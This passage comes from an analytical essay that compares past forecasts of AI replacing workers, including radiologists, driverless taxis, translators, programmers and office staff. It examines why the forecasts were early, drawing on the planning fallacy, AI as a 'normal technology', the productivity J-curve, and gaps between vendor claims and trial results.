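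Both findings can be correct. McCrory himself notes that employers are hiring fewer young people in the exposed jobs. Official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had one does not count as an unemployed accountant or programmer. If firms stop hiring but dismiss nobody, the occupation's unemployment rate would hardly change, at least at first. Amodei told Axios that companies would stop opening new positions, then stop refilling old ones, and only then replace their staff. Young workers' employment is therefore a better early test of his forecast than the unemployment rate, although a weak economy would also lead companies to take the first two steps.

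Layoff announcements are a poor test of these forecasts. Axios listed layoffs of 6,000 people at Microsoft, 1,500 at Walmart and 500 at CrowdStrike as signs that AI had begun to replace workers, but only CrowdStrike cited AI as a reason, in the announcement Axios quoted. Companies may also cite AI because they would rather tell investors they are adopting it than admit they hired too many people.

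### How quickly agents are improving

The best argument for a short delay is that agents need no new machines. A driverless taxi service has to buy cars and map each city, but office workers already use computers, and a company can release a better model to all its customers on the day it is ready. Google's neural translation system spread quickly for the same reason. Agents have also improved within months on every test used to track them. The rare situations that held back driverless cars do less damage in an office, where an agent can usually stop and ask, and somebody can often correct a mistake before it matters.

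According to Axios, business leaders commonly expect change to come gradually and then suddenly. MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit* reports research that supports only the gradual part, with performance rising across many workplace tasks at once and no sudden shocks. But even if agents improve steadily, a small further gain could lead many companies to adopt them in the same year if those companies are all waiting for the same level of reliability.

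In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta would "probably in 2025" have an AI that could work as a mid-level engineer. In July 2026 he said that agents had advanced more slowly than he had expected. This admission deserves some weight because he was spending enormous sums on AI and had good reason to sound optimistic. But it may partly reflect Meta's own difficulties, since its models trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic for much of that time.

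The period covered by McCrory's forecast about unemployment ends in July 2027, and Suleyman's ends a month later. Both men could be right if agents become able to do most computer tasks but employers still want people to assign the work, check it and take responsibility for it.

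## What the cases share and how the limits were discounted

The forecasts rested on very different evidence, and different obstacles delayed them.

| Case | Forecast and deadline | Result behind it | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | Hinton, 2016: deep learning better than radiologists by 2021, perhaps 2026 | Image recognition, above all ImageNet | Tools that each look for one finding, and the rule that a physician must sign |
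| Driverless taxis | Brin, 2012: people could experience the cars by 2017. Zimmer, 2016: most Lyft rides by 2021 | Road tests with a driver ready to take over | Rare situations |
| Tesla | Musk, 2015: complete autonomy by the end of 2017 | Supervised driving | Rare situations, which supervisors corrected |
| Translators | Researchers surveyed in 2016: machines as good as an untrained bilingual person by 2024 | None named | Little or no delay |
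| Programmers | Amodei, March 2025: AI writing 90% of code by September 2025 | Anthropic's own experience and steady gains by language models | Uneven adoption |
| Office workers | Amodei, May 2025: half of entry-level jobs gone by May 2030. Suleyman, February 2026: most computer tasks automated by August 2027 | AI-written code | Still open; so far, reliability and access to company systems |

The four claims behind a forecast of replacement had come true to very different degrees by early December 2026.

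| Case | Beats people on a test | Holds up in real use | Fits law, workflow and payment | Fewer workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | For some single findings, since the late 2010s | Mixed | Rarely, for software working alone | No, about 10% more in ten years |
| Driverless taxis | No such test | Since 2020, in mapped areas | Since 2020, city by city | Too few rides to tell |
| Tesla | No such test | Since January 2026, on thin evidence | Since January 2026, in Texas and later Florida | No sign of it |
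| Translators | Not for whole articles in 2018 | Since 2016, for routine text | Since 2016, for routine text | Yes, since about 2021 |
| Programmers | Unclear, because the main benchmark is faulty | Since 2025, at some companies | Since 2025 | Only among the youngest, and the cause is disputed |
| Office workers | Since December 2025 on GDPval, counting ties; not on freelance projects | For some routine work | In part | Only among the youngest, and the cause is disputed |

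A model's success on tests was a poor guide to who would lose work. Translators have lost the most work, although in 2018 professionals still preferred human translations of whole articles to machine translations. Some of the most impressive test results were in radiology, yet the number of radiologists has grown.

### Why the delays differed

How much harm an error can do seems to best explain how quickly each system was deployed. Google could release its translation system at once because a wrong word in a news story does little harm, and a programmer can usually reverse a bad change. Deployment was slower in driving and cancer detection, where an error can mean a fatal crash or a cancer found two years late, and neither can be reversed.

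The riskiest systems also needed licences, new hardware or both, so it is hard to tell how much each factor mattered. Swedish breast screening partly separates them. Errors there are as serious as anywhere in medicine, but regions adopted the software easily because it connected to their existing systems and a radiologist still signed every result. This suggests that how well a system fits into existing work matters separately from how dangerous its errors are.

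How much of a job a system takes over affects employment more than it affects deployment. Translating is most of a translator's job, but besides writing code, a programmer decides what to build and checks that it works. Driving is most of a taxi driver's job, so taxi drivers could lose their jobs quickly once driverless cars are common.

Demand then determines how many workers remain. Suppose that a unit of some service takes an amount of labour *m*, which starts at 1, and that labour makes up a share *c* of the price. If customers get the whole benefit of any saving, the price becomes *cm* + 1 − *c*. With an elasticity of demand *e*, which measures how strongly orders respond to price, employment is

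*m* × (*cm* + 1 − *c*)^(−*e*).

A small cut in the labour needed per unit raises employment only if the elasticity of demand (*e*) times labour's share of the price (*c*) is greater than 1. If the elasticity is 1 and labour is the whole price, halving the labour per unit doubles orders and employment stays the same. If labour is a quarter of the price, at the same elasticity, halving it lowers the price by only 12.5%, so orders rise by 14% and employment falls by 43%.

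This weakens Hinton's argument that elastic demand protects radiologists, because the price of a scan also covers the machine, the technologist and the building. However, the formula leaves out that doctors order more scans when results come back sooner. It also assumes that every extra unit still needs a worker. Extra free translations did not need a translator, so the enormous demand for them did not help translators.

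With four differences and only six cases, it would be easy to find some pattern that fits. The link between errors with minor consequences and quick deployment is plausible mainly because there is an obvious reason for it.

### How the forecasters discounted the limits

Few of the forecasters explained their reasoning at length, and Hinton spoke for less than a minute, so any account of where they went wrong is partly inferred.

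Hinton treated one task as the whole job when he advised people to stop training radiologists. Smith (2025) argues in *Why do we still have so many radiologists?* that people who build AI models know that radiologists read scans but not what else they do. He adds that engineers who don't understand the other tasks will be slow to design systems for them, so the ignorance that makes forecasts too early also slows automation. This is less true of general models, which can pick up tasks that nobody designed them for. Driverless taxis arrived late because driving itself turned out to be harder than expected. Amodei largely avoided confusing a task with a job in March 2025 by listing the work that programmers would still do.

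Another mistake is to read an average score as a limit on how badly a system can fail. Suppose that a system's overall accuracy is *A* and that one kind of case makes up a share *w* of the test. Its accuracy on that kind could be as low as

(*A* − (1 − *w*)) / *w*,

or zero if the result is negative. A system that is right 99% of the time could be right only half the time on a kind that makes up 2% of the test, and always wrong on a kind that makes up 1%. Mondal and Bhardwaj call this "distributional concealment". Prunty and colleagues compare an average score to knowing that a high jumper has cleared 85% of her attempts. Without the heights of the bars, nobody can say whether she will clear the next one.

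Averages can be misleading, as driverless cars show. Uber's software could not recognise a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, and the company's many test drives in Tempe did not reveal this flaw.

Forecasters also tended to assume that the remaining errors would disappear as fast as the first ones, but progress slowed even on ImageNet. The winning error rate fell by about 40% a year between 2012 and 2015, from 16.4% to 3.57%, then by only about 21% a year to reach 2.25% in 2017. Some of the slowdown came from faulty labels, which no system could be expected to match.

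Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that models typically solve a benchmark's easy questions first, including those they can answer by matching patterns in their training data, while a small group of hard questions stays unsolved for much longer. Models do eventually solve the hard questions too. They reached superhuman scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, within 18 months of its release. But a benchmark has a fixed number of questions, while new situations keep arising on a road or in a hospital. An insider who has seen models master several benchmarks in quick succession could therefore correctly predict that they will soon master the next one, but mistakenly expect them to master a job just as quickly.

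Musk's 2015 remark about how easy autonomy would be is the clearest example of this mistake. People who took research robots into ordinary homes had already noticed that homes vary far more than research settings. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) opens with a remark by Alexander Kleiner, who left academic research for the robot vacuum maker iRobot in 2014. He found it hard to build robots for millions of different homes, whereas most published results, including his own, came from "a handful of environments".

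In 2016 Hinton did not mention law or workflow, which are easy to dismiss as details that will be resolved once the technology works. Yet they affected the advantage he was counting on, deep learning's greater experience. A model gains new experience through retraining, and Gans quotes Mousa as saying that each retrained version needs new regulatory approval, even if regulators approved the previous one.

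Forecasters can also give law too much weight. Law explains little of the delay to driverless taxis, and the requirement for certified translations has given translators only weak protection.

Several forecasters predicted the future of jobs they did not know. Hinton based his idea of a radiologist on one former student, and Suleyman made predictions about lawyers and accountants. Gans says he has often seen scientists go from what they know to calls for action that they don't fully understand.

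Lobentanzer reports that in METR's first trial of AI programming tools, 34 economists expected AI to cut the developers' time by 39% and 54 machine learning experts expected 38%. The developers themselves expected 24%, but they became slower. Both groups of outsiders were further off than the developers, and knowing how the models worked gave the machine learning experts hardly any advantage over the economists.

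Knowing the work did not guarantee an accurate forecast. The developers were badly wrong too, and Musk was wrong even though he ran a car company. Forecasters also sometimes underestimate AI. In the earlier Copilot trial, which used a small, self-contained task, freelancers guessed a gain of about 35%, but the measured gain was 56%.

### The planning fallacy and the outside view

In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take even when one knows that similar projects took longer than planned. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, students writing a thesis expected to finish in 34 days on average and took 56. Fewer than a third finished by the day they had predicted. Even when the students were asked to assume that everything went as badly as possible, their predictions averaged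 49 days.

The usual explanation is that people take an inside view, imagining the steps of their own project and how each will go. They can't foresee most of what will go wrong, because there are too many possible problems and each is unlikely. Taking the outside view means ignoring the details and looking at how long similar projects took.

Lobentanzer considers the disappointing results of AI projects consistent with the planning fallacy. This explanation fits Musk, Ford and Baidu well, since they were predicting their own progress, but it fits Hinton badly, because he was not planning to introduce AI in any hospital. Buehler and his colleagues found that people who predicted someone else's progress did not share the optimism. If the planning fallacy fully explained these forecasts, Hinton's should have been too cautious.

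The errors varied too much in size for a simple correction. The students took about 1.6 times as long as they expected. Brin's forecast took eight years to come true instead of five, also 1.6 times as long. If Tesla's driverless service in Austin counts as what Musk promised in 2015, it took ten years instead of two, or five times as long. The researchers who forecast 2024 for machine translation probably allowed enough time.

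Hinton could have considered the older mammography software, which had spread widely by 2010 while hospitals still needed as many radiologists as before. Carnegie Mellon's self-driving truck of 1986 was already 30 years old when Ford and Lyft made their forecasts. Either precedent would have suggested a much later date.

But Hinton could have answered that the right comparison was with other uses of deep learning, which had overtaken older methods of recognising speech and images within a few years. On that comparison, the outside view supports him. Because the choice of comparison can decide the answer, a sensible forecaster would try several and become less confident if they gave different answers. Hinton allowed for no such doubt when he called his forecast "completely obvious".

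### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a broader explanation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish inventing new methods from developing products, from a person or firm deciding to use a product, and from the product spreading through society. Each of these has its own speed limits, so a sudden advance in methods may not change the economy suddenly. Benchmarks measure progress in methods, which Narayanan and Kapoor say people often mistake for progress in products.

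Their best example compares driverless cars with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. Both improved through a loop in which a better system produces better data, which improves the system further. AlphaZero needed a few hours because losing a practice game harms no one. Driverless cars took more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could expand each round of driving.

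Even where safety is less important, people need time to change how they work. A survey found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. They benefited once they had redesigned their factories around production lines, retrained workers and reorganised the work.

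This account explains radiology and driverless cars well. It also allows for the exception of translators, whom Narayanan and Kapoor list with copywriters among the few occupations that had suffered substantial job losses. They note that language models have made a translation product relatively trivial to build, so the gap between method and product almost disappeared. Most translation errors also do little harm.

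Programming fits the account less well. Claude went from writing very little of Anthropic's code to writing most of it in about 15 months rather than decades, though an AI company is far from a typical employer. The account fits the evidence on results better, since the extra code from GitHub developers led to relatively few extra releases.

The account can explain almost any speed of change after the fact, because one can always say that a slower change faced more limits. To use it for prediction, a forecaster has to say beforehand which limits will matter. Narayanan and Kapoor do this for dangerous work, where they predict that adoption will usually remain slow.

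In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay for the Knight Institute, they also call claims of rapid and widespread job displacement unlikely to come true, and they name Amodei's as an example. If half of entry-level office jobs disappear by May 2030, their assessment will have been substantially wrong.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. Its argument is mainly about systems more capable than today's, which might redesign workplaces themselves. The six cases can't settle whether such systems could do this, because people had to do the reorganising in all of them.

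### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain how a useful technology can seem useless at first. Economists usually measure productivity growth as whatever growth in output remains after subtracting the contributions of labour and capital:

productivity growth = output growth − (labour's share × labour growth) − (capital's share × capital growth).

A firm that adopts a major new technology has to train people and redesign its processes. This work uses labour and capital, but official statistics mostly don't count the result as output. Suppose a chain of clinics has 5% of its staff reorganise its work around new software and treats 5% fewer patients that year. Its measured productivity falls by about 5%, although the staff have produced something valuable. Later, the new procedures help the clinics treat more patients, and measured productivity rises by more than true productivity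 because the statistics never counted the earlier investment. Plotted over time, the error in measured productivity dips and then rises, forming a J.

In the version of their paper published in 2021, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting such hidden investment in computer hardware and software would raise the level of American productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9%.

The J-curve fits the early use of AI in offices, where companies have to reorganise before they benefit. It is much less useful for driverless cars, because it assumes that the technology already works. Lyft missed its deadline because the cars did not work well enough, not because its managers were slow to reorganise around them.

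*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) places AI-assisted programming at the bottom of the curve. It argues that companies have adopted the tools but not yet the careful specifications and checks that would make them productive. It cites Census Bureau data in which most firms that adopted industrial AI early had short-term disruption followed by improvement. The slowdown in METR's first trial only partly resembles such a dip, because the developers took longer to finish the tasks themselves rather than setting time aside to build something that the statistics miss.

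A technology at the bottom of a J-curve looks the same as one that will never produce a benefit. Insurers paid for mammography software for 17 years, and the expected benefit never came. Someone defending it in 2008 could have said that hospitals were still learning to use it. The J-curve is a reason not to give up on a technology too early, but it is very weak evidence that any particular technology will succeed.

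Brynjolfsson thinks the rise in productivity has now begun. *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports his estimate that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the past decade. He says the economy is entering a "harvest phase", and he pointed to revised figures that lowered the estimate of job growth in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Output was growing at a healthy pace, so fewer new workers means more output per worker.

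The revision of 403,000 jobs explains little of the improvement. It is about 0.25% of the roughly 160 million jobs in the United States, so it adds only about 0.25 percentage points to productivity growth. The rest has to come from strong output and weak hiring, which can have many causes besides AI. Brynjolfsson himself says several more periods of growth are needed to confirm a trend. The economist Torsten Slok expressed doubt about the J-curve and saw no sign of AI in the figures for employment, productivity or inflation.

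Data on individual companies are also inconclusive. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that large American companies with deeper AI adoption did not consistently have higher revenue per employee from 2016 to 2025. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas suggests that the economy may still be on the falling part of the curve, held back by tasks that AI does not yet speed up, though he expects the benefits to appear fairly soon.

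### Expected and measured benefits

Lobentanzer's 2026 review compares what people expected from AI with what trials found. Its most useful evidence outside programming is about AI scribes, which listen to a doctor's appointment and draft the notes. Microsoft advertised that its scribe, DAX, saved an average of five minutes per appointment. In one study, DAX cut the time doctors spent on records from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient, but their after-hours work increased.

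A randomised trial of 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, found no significant time saving from DAX. Nabla, a rival scribe, cut the time spent on notes by 9.5%. Microsoft's figure may cover more than note-writing, so comparing it with these results is not quite fair, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

Doctors in the trial used the scribes in only about a third of appointments, and roughly 15% of those given a scribe never used it. If Nabla saved time only when doctors switched it on, the saving in those appointments was about

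9.5% / 0.32 ≈ 30%.

That is a substantial benefit, although doctors may have chosen the appointments where the tool would help most. A vendor that measured only those appointments could honestly report three times the saving that the hospital got. Much of the disappointment with such tools could therefore come from how seldom people use them.

People also misjudge the benefit after the fact. In a study of 252 doctors, 86.5% thought a scribe had reduced the time they spent on notes, but they were no more likely to have saved time than the others. METR's developers made the same kind of mistake. When staff give an executive enthusiastic reports, they may be describing relief from a tedious task. That relief is worth something, but it does not mean the company needs fewer people.

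Lobentanzer attributes the shortfalls to tools that fit badly into existing work, the time needed to check their output, and measures that don't match what was promised. His examples vary in quality. He compares IBM's claim that its Watson system agreed with specialists in up to 96% of lung cancer cases to a Korean study that found 48.9% agreement. But the Korean patients had colon cancer, and counting acceptable alternatives raised the agreement to 65.8%. Several of the tools he covers are also older than today's models. The review makes a good case for discounting a vendor's figures, but it doesn't establish how much to discount them for a system released in late 2026.

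### Early, but perhaps not wrong

Hinton now calls his forecast "way early", and Smith, who criticises it, accepts that Hinton "might someday be right". The defence that such forecasts were only early has some force, because machines kept improving in every case. Margondai and colleagues find that when AI overtakes experts on a test, it often rises from well below their level to match or exceed it within one or two years. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, experts scored 65% and the best model 39% in late 2023. Leading models overtook the experts within about a year.

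Whether being early excuses a wrong forecast depends on what the forecast was for. Someone who told a city in 2012 to prepare for driverless taxis by 2017 gave useful advice even though the taxis came three years late, but telling students in 2016 not to become radiologists was bad advice because it depended on the date being right.

A forecast that is merely early should be getting closer to coming true. The forecasts about driverless taxis and AI-written code are getting closer. Hinton's prediction about reading images may be too, but the number of radiologists has risen for ten years, while his forecast implied it would fall.

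Amodei and Suleyman have a stronger reply, that today's systems differ from those of 2016. A radiology tool looked for one finding, while a language model can write a contract and check a spreadsheet, and reaches customers through software they already have. *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* argues that several features of radiology make it a poor guide to other occupations.

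Gans draws the opposite lesson. He compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine. A canary can die for reasons other than poisonous air, so its survival is more informative than its death. He argues that because radiology seemed so exposed to AI, its survival should make people more confident about other jobs. But although radiology's digital images made it an easy target for developers, its licensing rules and the consequences of errors made it one of the hardest occupations to replace. Most office workers have much less legal protection, so radiology's survival may be weaker evidence about their jobs than Gans suggests.

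But general ability does not remove the need for reliability. In the Asterisk discussion *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra asks how well skills that models learn from games and simulations carry over to messier tasks such as booking flights. She says there are no great tests of this, partly because outsiders don't know what the models trained on. Narayanan and Kapoor add that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so developers may have to learn it separately in each industry or even each company. Programming was an exception because its codebases are written down.

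A tool can also become widely available quickly without being used much at work. In 2024, anyone with an internet connection could try a chatbot, but chatbot use accounted for at most a few per cent of working hours. That figure is more than two years old, however, and agents now do much longer tasks than chatbots did then, so a ten-year delay like the one in radiology would be a poor default assumption for office work.

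The forecasters can also point out that experts have often been too cautious about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys panels of experts and experienced forecasters, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. If people in the field were generally too optimistic, they would have overestimated test scores too. The machine learning experts who predicted the result of METR's trial, however, greatly overestimated how much AI would help at work. Together these findings suggest that the mistake lies mostly in inferring from test scores how useful AI will be on the job.

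This is suggestive at best, because the institute's panel and the famous forecasters are different people. The median expert can be cautious while Musk is overoptimistic, and journalists are much more likely to quote Musk.

Most of the forecasters also led companies that benefited when investors and customers believed them. Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. Financial interest remains a possible explanation for the forecasts, because someone promoting a company would have named much the same dates as a sincere optimist.
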